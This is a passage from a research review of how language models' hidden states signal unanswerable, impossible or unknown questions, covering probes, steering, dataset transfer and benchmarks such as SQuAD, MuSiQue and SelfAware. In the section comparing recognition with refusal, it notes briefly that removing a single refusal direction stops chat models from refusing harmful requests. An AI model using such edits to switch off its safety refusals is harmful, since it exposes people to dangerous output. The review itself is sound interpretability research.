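Balanced accuracy, a fairer measure, falls from 0.84 to 0.72 for Llama and from 0.82 to 0.74 for Gemma, averaged over all twelve transfers from one dataset to another. Resetting the threshold brings it back to 0.80 and 0.79. The direction therefore carries over between these datasets, but setting the threshold requires some questions from the new dataset, and in this study those questions had labels.

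One result may be a mistake. After the reset, Llama's Natural Questions direction still flags 71% of the answerable MuSiQue questions and 96% of the unanswerable ones. By the rule for choosing τ, this threshold is no better than flagging questions at random. The other directions at the same layer and token do much better on MuSiQue.

MuSiQue was also the exception in the comparison with the classifier. When neither method had seen the test dataset, the direction's F1, averaged across classes, was 1.8 to 11.9 points higher than the classifier's on the other three datasets but 8.4 to 12.2 points lower on MuSiQue. The direction was significantly more accurate than the classifier in 7 of the 12 moves between datasets for each model with its old threshold, and in 11 for Llama and 10 for Gemma when the threshold was reset.

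However, the classifier's threshold was never reset, so the classifier may have lost mainly because its threshold was in the wrong place. The high AUROCs that Kamiński and colleagues found for transferred probes are consistent with this explanation.

A single direction seems to capture most of what this method can extract. Summing the scores of the two best candidate directions from different layers and tokens raised the average F1 by only 0.19 points after the thresholds were reset. The directions also work, though less well, on two datasets without passages, one of which consists partly of false-premise questions.

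### What the errors look like

Lavi and colleagues checked 100 of the direction's errors by hand, 50 from SQuAD and 50 from Natural Questions, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. They judged 53 to be real failures of the direction and attributed 26 to wrong dataset labels. In another 12, the passage contained the answer but didn't clearly present it as an answer to the question. Six questions had faulty grammar or spelling, and 3 passages made sense only with the article's title, which the prompt left out.

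Wrong labels were most common among the unanswerable Natural Questions items, where they accounted for 11 of 25 errors. Some of these labels were wrong because the substitute paragraph answered the query. For example, the paragraph paired with a query about where the ileum is located in the body describes it as the third and final part of the small intestine.

The detector's scores on Natural Questions are therefore somewhat too low, but it is unclear by how much because the researchers examined only its errors. Some of the answers counted as correct must also have wrong labels, and fixing those would lower the scores.

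### What steering shows

After choosing a direction, Lavi and colleagues tested whether it controls abstention. They added αv̂ to the hidden state at the chosen layer and token, with α between −2 and 2, and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each reply was an abstention. The table shows the average results at α = −2 and α = 2.

| Strength α | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Balanced accuracy |
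|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 0.51 |
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

At full strength, the vector makes the models decline almost every question. Their balanced accuracy is then 0.51, compared with 0.50 for declining every question. The vector therefore does little to separate the questions the models should decline from those they should answer. As in the two-dimensional example, adding the same vector to every hidden state shifts all the questions in the same direction.

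The researchers picked this vector out of many because it raised the probability of "unanswerable" the most, and they measured abstention on validation questions, the same kind of data they had used to pick it. A vector chosen that way should make the model abstain, so the result is less surprising than it looks. The vector might encode "this passage lacks the answer" or something closer to "reply 'unanswerable'", and steering cannot show which.

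In the selection step, Lavi and colleagues added each candidate direction at its full length, so a candidate could also be chosen partly because it was long. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) computes class-average directions for several reasons to abstain, including ambiguous queries and gaps in the model's knowledge, and scales each one to length 1 because the lengths vary between layers.

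Still, the experiment goes further than the erasure test of Slobodkin and colleagues because it edits a layer near the middle of the model rather than the last layer. The direction's success as a detector is also more informative because it was selected for inducing abstention on any question, yet it separates the two classes nearly as well as a classifier trained to do so. At least in these models, a vector that induces abstention also tracks whether the passage contains the answer.

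Like the erasure test, though, it lacks a control that uses an unrelated direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) includes such a control in an experiment on PopQA, a set of factual questions that the models often could not answer. Steering Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with a difference of class averages turned an additional 44, 30 and 18 percent of their uncertain errors into abstentions, compared with 7, 9 and 1 percent for a random direction with matched side effects.

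The same steering changed few confident errors, raising abstention on them by only 5, 4 and 2 percentage points. At this strength, the vector mostly causes abstention in cases where the model was already unsure. The PopQA questions have answers, so this experiment concerns gaps in a model's knowledge, but it suggests why steering is an unpromising way to prevent made-up answers. Steering strong enough to make a model abstain when it is confidently wrong may also stop it from answering questions it could get right.

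### A fixed vector against trained judges

*You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the fixed vector with judges trained for the same task. Each prompt gave the model a passage and a question, then asked whether the passage contained enough information, with "1" for enough and "2" for not enough. The datasets were SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and two versions of MuSiQue, each with a balanced test set of 2,000 items.

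They computed the vector from 1,200 examples. Like Lavi and colleagues, they chose its layer by steering, but they took the layer where the steering score rose fastest. The main trained judge learned to output the right verdict from 2,000 labeled examples. It used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The table shows the average share of correct verdicts. "Asking" refers to the untrained model's own answer to the question about the passage.

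| Model | Asking | Vector, same dataset | Vector, new dataset | LoRA judge, same dataset | LoRA judge, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.628 | 0.787 | 0.753 | 0.868 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.675 | 0.794 | 0.763 | 0.876 | 0.697 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.713 | 0.825 | 0.802 | 0.912 | 0.689 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.638 | 0.760 | 0.738 | 0.884 | 0.638 |

The LoRA judge is clearly best on the dataset it was trained on. On a new dataset, its score drops by 18 to 25 points, to about the level of simply asking the model, while the vector's score drops by only 2 to 3.

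The vector's advantage over asking the model varies by dataset. On Qwen2.5-7B, vectors computed from other datasets beat asking by about 17 and 16 points on the two versions of MuSiQue and by 3 points on RepLiQA. On SQuAD 2.0, where the model already judges the passage well when asked, they did 1 point worse.

Like Lavi and colleagues, Luo and colleagues gave only the vector a new threshold for each dataset. They set it at the median score of the new questions, which needs no labels but assumes that half the questions are unanswerable. If only 10% were unanswerable, this threshold would still flag half of all the questions, including at least 44% of the answerable ones.

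The trained judges had to choose between "1" and "2" with whatever bias they had learned in training, and some of their failures look like a result of that bias. On Mistral-7B, the judge trained on RepLiQA scored 0.981 on RepLiQA but 0.499 and 0.500 on the two versions of MuSiQue, about what a judge would score by giving every item the same verdict.

Other experiments by Luo and colleagues suggest that much of the gap comes from this difference in thresholds. They trained a different kind of judge to decline multiple-choice questions, and resetting its threshold on new datasets recovered 6 to 8 points. They attribute most of its loss on those datasets to the decision rule.

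They also trained a small neural network to classify the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B and reset its threshold in the same way as the vector's. Both were built from three datasets and tested on the fourth. This time they measured the share of items that the whole system either answered correctly or rightly declined. With the vector, the system scored 0.827 on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.721 on RepLiQA, compared with 0.797 and 0.687 with the network. Both scored 0.625 on MuSiQue, but the model answered so few of that dataset's answerable questions correctly that a better classifier could hardly have made a visible difference.

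The vector still does better in this fairer comparison, by about 3 points on two datasets. The gap between the vector and the LoRA judge on new datasets was much larger, at 11 points, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

### Why class averages may transfer better

One explanation is that the vector has fewer fitted parameters. It does have fewer than the LoRA judge, which has about 3.5 million on the smallest Qwen model. The explanation is less obvious for logistic regression, whose weight vector has exactly as many numbers as the difference in means. The two methods differ in how they use the labels to set those numbers.

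Each number in the difference-in-means vector is the gap between two averages, computed independently of the other numbers. Logistic regression adjusts all its weights together to reduce errors on the training questions. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, this can find a direction that separates the classes better than the line between their averages. Adjusting the weights together also lets the classifier use combinations of features that predict the label in only one dataset, and there will be many such combinations with thousands of weights and 2,000 examples.

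*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes a related problem that arises even when no feature misleads the classifier. Suppose truth lies along one direction in the hidden states and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not at right angles to it. Variation in the unrelated feature then slightly changes the truth score. Logistic regression reduces this effect by tilting its direction away from the unrelated feature, and so away from the truth direction, while the difference in means does not tilt.

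A tilt fitted to one dataset's variation helps when the new dataset varies in the same way, but it can do harm when the new dataset varies differently. In the two-dimensional example, a classifier that had learned to give the first number no weight would use the direction (0, 1). Longer passages raise only the first number, so they would not affect its scores. If something in the new dataset raised the second number by 5 instead, the classifier's scores would rise by 5, while scores along v̂ would rise by only 4.

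Averaging does not remove misleading features. If the unanswerable questions in a dataset tend to be longer, their average hidden state will reflect length, and so will the vector computed from it. However, the method does not give length extra weight for helping to distinguish the classes in the training data.

The evidence does not show that fitting a dataset more closely always makes transfer worse. Luo and colleagues also trained a network, about the same size as the LoRA matrices, that edits the model's hidden states. On Qwen2.5-7B, this network scored 0.842 on its own dataset, compared with 0.912 for the LoRA judge, but did no better on new datasets, where it scored 0.678 and the judge scored 0.689.

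Luo and colleagues also tested how well vectors computed on one dataset worked on another, using five datasets. They had made two of these by replacing the context of multiple-choice questions with unrelated text. The vectors worked better on the larger model, with an average AUROC on a new dataset of 0.88 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.74 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. On the 7B model, the vector scored 0.815 when moved from SQuAD 2.0 to MuSiQue and 0.916 the other way. These scores are close to those Kamiński and colleagues report for trained probes on other models, which again suggests that the two methods differ more in their thresholds than in how they rank questions.

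How well a small model's vector works on other datasets can depend heavily on the choice of layer. In the five-dataset test, Luo and colleagues chose the layer that best separated the source dataset's own questions. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the RepLiQA vector then had an AUROC of 0.999 on RepLiQA but 0.552 on SQuAD 2.0, close to chance. When the layer was chosen by steering, a RepLiQA vector for the same model classified 73.4% of SQuAD items correctly. RepLiQA may be so easy to separate that scores on it barely help in choosing a layer. If so, steering may be more useful for choosing a layer than for proving what the vector represents.

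### Scores that need no answerability labels

The difference in means still needs labeled examples of both classes. Two methods try to do without them.

Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, measure how much a passage helps the model predict the words of the question. They convert the hidden states at every layer into next-token probabilities, using the step that the model normally applies only to the last layer. They do this once with the passage and once without it. If H(ℓ) is the average number of bits needed to encode each word of the question at layer ℓ, the score is

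LI = Σ over layers of [H(ℓ) without the passage − H(ℓ) with the passage]

A low score means the passage gave the model little usable information about the question, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that the question is unanswerable. The second pass processes only the question, so it adds just 1% to 16% to the computation. Kim and colleagues report that the score outperforms several uncertainty measures on three datasets of questions with passages.

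Their comparison with trained probes is harder to accept. On SQuAD, without an added instruction, the score was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for a last-layer probe and 26.1% for a first-layer one. Reversing the first-layer probe's yes-or-no answers would make it right 73.9% of the time, so something probably went wrong with the probes. Lavi and colleagues got far better results from the same kind of classifier. On Natural Questions, the new score was right only 55.9% of the time. The idea also has a weakness, because a well-made unanswerable question mentions things in the passage, so the passage should make the question's words easier to predict even though it doesn't contain the answer.

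*Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (Du, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts known to be answerable. Du averages their hidden states and scores a new prompt by its cosine distance from that average, assuming that unanswerable prompts lie further away. Du tested the method on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using matched pairs of answerable and unanswerable prompts such as "What is the 6th Fibonacci number?" and "What is the last Fibonacci number?"

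On 50 pairs of maths questions, the direction's AUROC was 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.63 to 0.73 for searching the models' replies for refusal words. On 30 pairs of Python questions, it was 0.77 to 0.82, but the gap between the classes was statistically significant for only one model. On 10 pairs of factual questions, it was 0.66 to 0.71, and the gap was not significant for any model.

Even the weak factual scores are probably too high. The answerable prompts being tested were also used to compute the average, so they lie closer to it than new prompts would. Du's significance test accounts for this by recomputing the average each time it shuffles the labels. Shuffled labels produced a gap as large as the real one about 36% to 57% of the time, but with only 10 pairs, the test could easily miss a modest effect.

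Wording may partly explain the maths result. In all three models, 19 of the 50 unanswerable maths prompts lay closer to the average factual question than to the average maths question. One of them asks for 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter, which reads partly like a factual question. The gap between the classes was also widest in layers 2 to 5, much earlier than the middle layers that Lavi and colleagues selected. Du acknowledges that the unanswerable prompts may simply contain unusual words.

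## Maths and code questions that have no valid answer

The cotangent of an angle is its cosine divided by its sine. The sine of −540° is 0, so cot(−540°) is undefined, yet a language model may answer 0. Similarly, the Python expression (1).startswith("1") raises an error because startswith is a string method and 1 is an integer, but a model may answer "True". Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, give both as examples of a common failure and ask where it comes from.

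A model may answer an impossible question because nothing in its hidden state marks the question as impossible before it starts to reply, or because the hidden state does mark it but this doesn't lead the model to abstain. Du and Hu argue for the second explanation and call it a routing failure. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems*, had already found a similar gap in what models write. The models could detect errors in unreasonable maths problems but still made up answers.

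### Pairs that differ in one detail

Whether a passage answers a question is sometimes debatable, so datasets such as Natural Questions contain wrong labels. The formal rules of maths and code leave less room for such mistakes. They also allow closely matched pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, because changing one number or one type can make a valid question impossible to answer.

Du and Hu had a language model write 800 pairs of maths questions in 16 categories and 800 pairs of Python questions in 8. Both questions in a pair involve the same operation. For example, one asks for the inverse of a matrix that has one, and the other for the inverse of a matrix that doesn't. Every unanswerable question breaks a rule, unlike the word problems in UMWP, many of which omit a fact. Du and Hu also left out real-world unknowns, such as the current number of active volcanoes, which had appeared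 in Du's earlier maths pairs.

Running the expressions confirmed most of the code labels. The answerable ones returned a value and the unanswerable ones raised the expected error, except for a category of expressions that never finish. Token count doesn't predict whether a question is answerable. Ranking the questions by it gives an AUROC of 0.498 on each dataset, and between 0.47 and 0.53 in every category.

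A few of the maths labels are debatable, because a model could answer the questions without making anything up. C(3, 10), the number of ways to choose 10 things from 3, is labelled unanswerable, but mathematicians commonly define it as 0. The factorial of 2.5 is also labelled unanswerable, although the gamma function extends factorials to such numbers and gives about 3.32.

### Removing the variation among answerable prompts

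Du and Hu's detector computes a difference in means after an extra step. It uses the hidden state h of the last prompt token at one layer, usually near the middle of the model. Du and Hu fit the detector on half of the questions and test it on the other half.

The extra step starts with the answerable training prompts alone. Principal component analysis finds the 100 perpendicular directions, v₁ to v₁₀₀, along which their hidden states vary most. Du and Hu then remove these directions from every hidden state, answerable or not:

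r(h) = h − Σ (h · vᵢ) vᵢ, summed over i = 1 to 100

The hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so most of the space remains. In this remaining space, which they call the null space, they subtract the average answerable state from the average unanswerable one and scale the result to length 1, which gives the direction d. The score of a new question is the cosine of the angle between its remaining hidden state and d:

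score = r(h) · d / ‖r(h)‖

A small example shows why the removal can help. Suppose each question is represented by two numbers, the first reflecting its topic and the second reflecting whether it is impossible. Two answerable questions lie at (2, 0) and (10, 0), and two impossible ones at (4, 2) and (12, 2). The class averages are (6, 0) and (8, 2), so the difference in means is (2, 2), which weights both numbers equally. Adding the two numbers gives scores of 2 and 10 for the answerable questions and 6 and 14 for the impossible ones. One answerable question scores higher than an impossible one, so AUROC is 0.75. The answerable questions vary only in the first number. Removing that number leaves both answerable questions with a score of 0 and both impossible ones with a score of 2, which raises AUROC to 1.

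The method's mean AUROC was 0.939 across 11 instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Scores ranged from 0.841, for SmolLM2-1.7B on code, to 0.993, for Qwen3-32B on maths. An ordinary difference in means, without the removal, averaged 0.907. The removal improved the score in 19 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset.

Du and Hu suggest that the 100 removed components hold what answerable prompts have in common, such as topic and sentence structure, but not whether a prompt is answerable. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that a difference in means computed only within those components had a mean AUROC of 0.890. The removed components therefore also distinguish impossible questions from answerable ones, whether through the questions' meaning or their wording.

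The removal does little to help a trained linear classifier. Across four combinations of model and dataset, a linear support vector machine averaged 0.983 with the full hidden states and 0.978 with the null space alone. Du and Hu accept this and claim only that the removal makes the signal easier for a simple method to find. Finding it still requires labelled examples of both classes, since the best direction they found in the null space without labels had an AUROC of 0.675.

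The hidden state also seems more informative than the variety of the model's replies. Du and Hu drew ten replies from a Llama model to each of 100 maths prompts and measured semantic entropy, which is high when the replies differ in meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.625, compared with 0.841 for a hidden-state detector on the same prompts.

### Which impossible questions are easy to detect

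The overall score does not show the large differences between categories. The table gives averages and ranges across eight models that Du and Hu tested at an earlier stage.

| Category | Example | Mean AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent series | the sum of n² over all n | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Common divisor of an irrational number | gcd(6, π) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Division by zero | 84 ÷ 0 | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 |
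| Undefined name in code | undef + 1 | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Invalid value in code | int('abc') | 0.82 | 0.65–0.92 |
| Undefined trigonometric value | tan(π/2) | 0.77 | 0.67–0.87 |
| Missing method in code | (5).append(1) | 0.77 | 0.63–0.89 |
| Inverse of a singular matrix | rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) | 0.77 | 0.55–0.96 |

A single symbol, such as a 0 after a division sign or a π inside gcd, is enough to identify some of the easiest questions. For the matrix, a model must work out that the determinant, 2 × 2 − 4 × 1, is 0. Gemma 2 and Mistral-7B score close to chance on this category, at about 0.55, while Qwen-14B scores 0.96. The larger model may do part of the calculation before it starts to reply.

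Both of Du and Hu's opening examples come from categories where the average signal is weak. The first, cot(−540°), is an undefined trigonometric value, and the second, (1).startswith("1"), calls a missing method. Individual questions can differ from their category's average, but it is quite possible that the signal was weak or absent for these two. Theَ question 84 ÷ 0 would better illustrate a model that answers despite a clear internal signal.

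Du and Hu deny that a few easy categories produce the overall result. As evidence, they report that AUROC correlates across categories with a measure of how far apart the classes lie in the null space (average rank correlation 0.73). This helps explain which categories are easy, but it doesn't improve detection in the difficult ones.

There is a better answer to the suspicion that the direction measures difficulty. The direction separated impossible questions from answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but hard answerable questions from easy ones with an AUROC of only 0.61.

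Length is a greater concern on other datasets. In the AbstentionBench benchmark's version of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, length alone almost separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Du and Hu selected a subset on which length did no better than chance (AUROC 0.500), and their method still scored 0.799. This much lower score doesn't suggest that length inflated their main result of 0.939, because it comes from different questions and their own pairs were already matched for length.

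### Comparing recognition with refusal

To explain why models answer anyway, Du and Hu compare their direction with one that controls the refusal of harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed this second direction as the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Removing it from every layer and token largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

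Du and Hu reason that if models used the same mechanism to decline impossible questions as to refuse harmful ones, the cosine between the impossibility and harm-refusal directions should be close to 1. They computed the harm-refusal direction for each model from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Its cosine with the impossibility direction averaged 0.087 and ranged from 0.020 to 0.130.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Du and Hu's cosines are 2 to 13 times their random baseline, so their directions are slightly related. The low cosines do rule out the directions being the same, but most pairs of unrelated concepts would also have a low cosine, so a low value can't show that an expected connection is missing.

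The result also depends on removing the 100 components. The average cosine is 0.240 with the full hidden states, and 0.781 for Gemma-3-4B on code. On average, the removed components account for 81% of the full cosine. Du and Hu attribute this overlap to shared topic, format and syntax. But the same components separate impossible from answerable questions with an AUROC of 0.890, so removing them may also discard a real link between recognizing a problem and refusing.

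The full cosine is positive in all 22 combinations, so impossible questions lie, on average, further along the harm-refusal direction than answerable ones. That direction alone separates the maths classes with a mean AUROC of 0.834. It would help to know how this shift compares with the one a harmful request produces. If it is much smaller, the models may not reach the point where they refuse.

Refusing a harmful request is also an odd model for replying to an impossible calculation. A good reply to 84 ÷ 0 is "undefined", which answers the question, while "I can't help with that" does not. Du and Hu therefore built another direction from the models' own behavior. For each of four models and both datasets, they took about 50 impossible questions and labeled whether the model's reply acknowledged the problem. They then averaged the hidden states for the questions the model flagged and subtracted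 the average for those it answered anyway.

| Directions compared | Mean cosine | Combinations of model and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility and harm refusal | 0.087 | 22 |
| Impossibility and flagging the problem | 0.40 | 6 |
| Flagging the problem and harm refusal | 0.08 | 6 |

The overall cosine of 0.40 summarises values that range from 0.16 to 0.59. It excludes Qwen3-8B, whose reply labels had no second check, and including that model lowers it to 0.38. Three of the eight confidence intervals include zero. Each average used to compute the flagging direction comes from only 15 to 34 questions, and noise in such averages tends to pull cosines toward zero, so the true alignment may be closer.

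None of the labeled replies was a plain refusal such as "I cannot answer". Du and Hu take this as a sign that recognition doesn't reach the refusal mechanism. A simpler reading is that models have learned to output "undefined" or the name of the Python error, as in a textbook.

### The same pattern before instruction tuning

On the maths questions, the impossibility direction had a mean AUROC of 0.977 across six base models, which had not been through instruction tuning, the stage in which developers usually teach refusal. The signal evidently develops without instruction tuning.

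The cosine with the harm-refusal direction is also low before instruction tuning. Tuning changed it by between −0.008 and +0.110, with a mean of +0.037. Du and Hu conclude that the separation largely comes from pretraining. The biggest change, in Qwen3-8B, is as large as the range of cosines among the tuned models, but the two directions are still far from aligned in that model.

The cleanest comparison is between Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the Llama-3.1-70B base model, because Meta confirms that both come from the same pretraining run. Their cosines differ by only 0.0001. But the base model rarely refuses anything, so its "harm-refusal" direction separates harmful from harmless prompts but has not been shown to control refusal. Du and Hu could not make this comparison for the flagging direction, which requires a model that follows instructions.

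### Steering models toward and away from "undefined"

To test whether the impossibility direction affects replies, Du and Hu added it to the hidden state at every step of generation. If it does, adding it should make the model give replies such as "undefined" to answerable questions. Subtracting it should make the model answer impossible questions it would otherwise have flagged. As a control, they repeated the test with a random direction of equal length.

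They counted only questions the unsteered model had handled correctly, and measured how many of those replies flipped under steering. The table shows the effect in percentage points above the random direction, at the best of four steering strengths.

| Model | Maths, added | Maths, subtracted | Code, added | Code, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
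| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

Only Mistral-7B responded strongly, by at least 30 points, in both directions on both datasets. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-14B did so only on code. Mistral-7B may have done better because it tolerates large changes to its hidden states. Du and Hu count gibberish as a failure to flip, and at the second-highest strength Mistral-7B produced it in about 10% of cases, compared with 32% to 46% for the others.

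The samples are small. Gemma-3-4B had flagged only 15 of the impossible code questions, so its 40-point effect amounts to six replies. Choosing the best of four strengths on the same questions used for scoring also somewhat inflates the measured effects.

Language models helped to label the replies, and the first author reviewed only the uncertain cases. In a second check of Mistral-7B's code replies, 10 of 37 apparent flips were wrong, often because the model had given a normal answer and then added an irrelevant warning. Correcting them did not change the model's best effect. Compared with an earlier keyword-based count, the stricter labels lowered 17 of 24 effects, including those for questions with passages. Label errors could therefore change the size of the steering effects and the 0.40 cosine, but not the 0.939, which depends on whether the questions are valid, not on the replies.

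The steering was also very strong. Du and Hu used 5, 10, 20 and 40 times σ, the standard deviation of the training hidden states along the direction. If σ was computed from equal numbers of answerable and impossible questions, the two class averages differ by at most 2σ, so even the weakest setting moved the hidden state at least 2.5 times that difference. Reaching 30 points on Mistral-7B took between 10σ and 40σ, which is at least 5 to 20 times the difference. The experiment shows that the direction can change replies when pushed far beyond its usual range, but not how much it affects them at ordinary strengths.

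The effect was rarely a plain refusal. When Du and Hu counted only explicit phrases such as "I cannot", 47 of the 48 measurable results showed an effect of 5 points or less. The direction mostly leads models to describe a problem, which supports their view that it isn't a general refusal direction.

Steering had less effect in a broader test of 16 models. Using each model's best steering strength reduced made-up answers to impossible questions by an average of 13 percentage points on maths and 9 on code, and by 0.4 points on SQuAD 2.0 questions whose passage lacked the answer. The test used cruder labels, and no comparison with random steering is reported.

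Du and Hu's earlier keyword-based experiment gives some idea of how much steering also makes models refuse answerable questions. At the lowest strength, steering Mistral-7B raised refusals of impossible maths questions by 25 points more than random steering did, and refusals of answerable ones by only 2 points. This gap may exist because the impossible questions were already closer to the point where the model flags a problem. At a much higher strength, Qwen-14B refused every maths question, answerable or not.

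### Is the failure in recognition or in routing?

Du and Hu claim that the models' hidden states indicate when a question is impossible, and that this signal often doesn't lead the models to abstain because the mechanism that refuses harmful requests does not use it. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

One objection is that the high AUROC might come mainly from questions the models flagged anyway, with little signal on the ones they got wrong. Du and Hu don't separate the two groups, but their figures are enough to test this. If a model flags a share f of the impossible questions, then

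overall AUROC = f × AUROC on flagged questions + (1 − f) × AUROC on questions answered anyway

No AUROC can exceed 1, so if a model flagged a fraction f of the questions, the AUROC on the questions it answered anyway is at least (overall AUROC − f) / (1 − f). On maths, Qwen3-8B flagged half of the labeled questions and had an overall AUROC of 0.992, so its AUROC on the questions it answered anyway is at least 0.984, if the labeled questions are typical of the dataset. The same calculation gives at least 0.97 for Qwen3-14B and 0.78 for Mistral-7B.

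The hidden states of the two Qwen models clearly distinguish impossible questions from valid ones, even when the models go on to answer the impossible ones. Du and Hu define recognition as a signal that a simple linear method can find. A model could have this signal without understanding why 84 ÷ 0 has no value, and for the easiest categories the signal could be little more than the presence of a symbol associated with impossible questions.

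The claim about routing needs more qualification, because the signal may well lead to abstention often. Without steering, the four models flagged the problem in 184 of 386 labeled replies (48%) across both datasets. The positive cosines between the impossibility and flagging directions also mean that, on average, flagged questions lie further along the impossibility direction than answered ones. These results fit a weak or unreliable connection between the signal and the reply better than they fit no connection.

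Du's earlier study gives a small example of how the link between a prompt's representation and the model's answer may differ between models. Two impossible questions, one about the next prime after the largest prime and one about π for a square, were unusually far from the average answerable prompt in both Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B. Qwen correctly called them undefined, while Llama made up answers.

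Some refusals also don't depend on the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for several kinds of request that a model should decline. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported requests had cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31 with the harm-refusal direction, yet strong steering along any of them raised the model's refusal rate on harmless test requests from 50% to about 90% or more. When Joad and colleagues removed the harm-refusal direction, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

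Perpendicular directions can affect each other as a model runs. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, constructed a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the usual one. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers, because each layer transforms the hidden state nonlinearly. The angle between the recognition and refusal directions at one layer therefore can't rule out a connection between them in later layers.

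Du and Hu acknowledge that they compared only two routes to abstention and that others may exist. To check whether a single direction was too narrow a summary of recognition, they also described impossibility with ten directions in four combinations of model and dataset. Together, the ten directions captured at most 4% of the harm-refusal direction's squared length, which strengthens the case that recognition and harm refusal are different.

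*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026), an independent study, supports a more general distinction between recognizing that a question is flawed and saying so. It used 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, each missing a necessary fact or containing contradictory conditions. On seven models, the researchers trained one linear probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model treated it as solvable in its written work.

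The solvability probe had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.87, and the probe for the model's stated verdict had one of 0.83 to 0.94. The cosine between their directions was 0.26 to 0.65, which includes Du and Hu's 0.40. When Xiros and colleagues warned the models that a problem might be unsolvable, only the verdict probe's prediction changed in 19% to 55% of the unsolvable cases, and only the solvability probe's changed in 7% to 18%. Similarly, Slobodkin and colleagues found that, for questions about passages, a hint greatly changed the replies but barely changed the probe's score.

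Xiros and colleagues read hidden states from the text the models wrote, so their results don't show what the models represented before replying. The verdict probe's task was also easier because that text often contains the verdict. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) examines the same gap in models that reason at length before answering.

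## Questions nobody can answer and names the model does not know

Some questions, such as whether we are alone in the universe, have no known answer. A model can recognize one of these known-unknowns only from what it learned in training about which matters remain open, because the question doesn't break a rule, as 84 ÷ 0 does, or come with a passage that could be checked for an answer. Models also get ordinary questions about people and places that their training data barely mentioned. "I don't know" is a good reply in both cases, but the evidence suggests that hidden states reflect them differently.

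### What SelfAware counts as unanswerable

The main test set for known-unknowns is SelfAware. Yin and colleagues sorted 100 of its 1,032 unanswerable questions by hand.

| Kind of question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completely subjective | 27% | Would you rather go into space or explore the deep sea? |
| No scientific consensus | 25% | Are we alone in the universe? |
| Philosophical | 23% | How could god be born from nothingness? |
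| Imagination | 15% | What will be the fastest transport in 2050? |
| Too many variables | 10% | How long will $24 last at $3 or $5 a week? |

Some of these labels are debatable. The money problem has a natural answer, because $24 lasts 8 weeks at $3 a week and just under 5 weeks at $5. A chat model asked about space and the deep sea could reasonably pick one or explain that it has no preference. Only the open scientific questions and the guesses about the future, which make up 40% of the sample, clearly have no known answer. Two volunteers who judged 100 questions didn't match the labels perfectly either, averaging an F1 of 84.93%, compared with 75.47% for GPT-4 in 2023.

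Of SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions, 1,487 come from SQuAD, where crowdworkers wrote each question about a paragraph in front of them. SelfAware leaves out these paragraphs, so some of the questions may be hard to interpret, and a model that declines one is not necessarily making a mistake.

### Abstention unrelated to answerability

In a 2026 experiment, researchers gave all 3,369 SelfAware questions to Meta's 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained a linear probe on the last prompt token's hidden state at each layer. By about layer 15, the probe separated held-out answerable and unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, although Kamiński and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.94 on SelfAware from the words alone.

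A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, judged whether each of Llama's replies was an abstention.

| Questions | Answered | Declined | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 780 | 252 | 24.4% |
| Answerable | 1,696 | 641 | 27.4% |

Llama declined 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones, so the balanced accuracy of its abstentions was (0.244 + 0.726) / 2 = 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. The gap of three percentage points could be chance, so the safest conclusion is that Llama's abstentions were unrelated to whether a question was answerable.

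This may have been related to what the model could answer. Wagner (2026) found in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* that the same model correctly answered only 42% of a sample of SelfAware's answerable questions. Many of the 641 refusals may therefore have replaced wrong answers, but the published counts don't show how many.

### Which unanswerable questions the model answers

The experimenters also computed a difference-in-means direction at layer 15 and scored every question along it. They subtracted the average for unanswerable questions from the average for answerable ones, so a lower score means a question looks more unanswerable.

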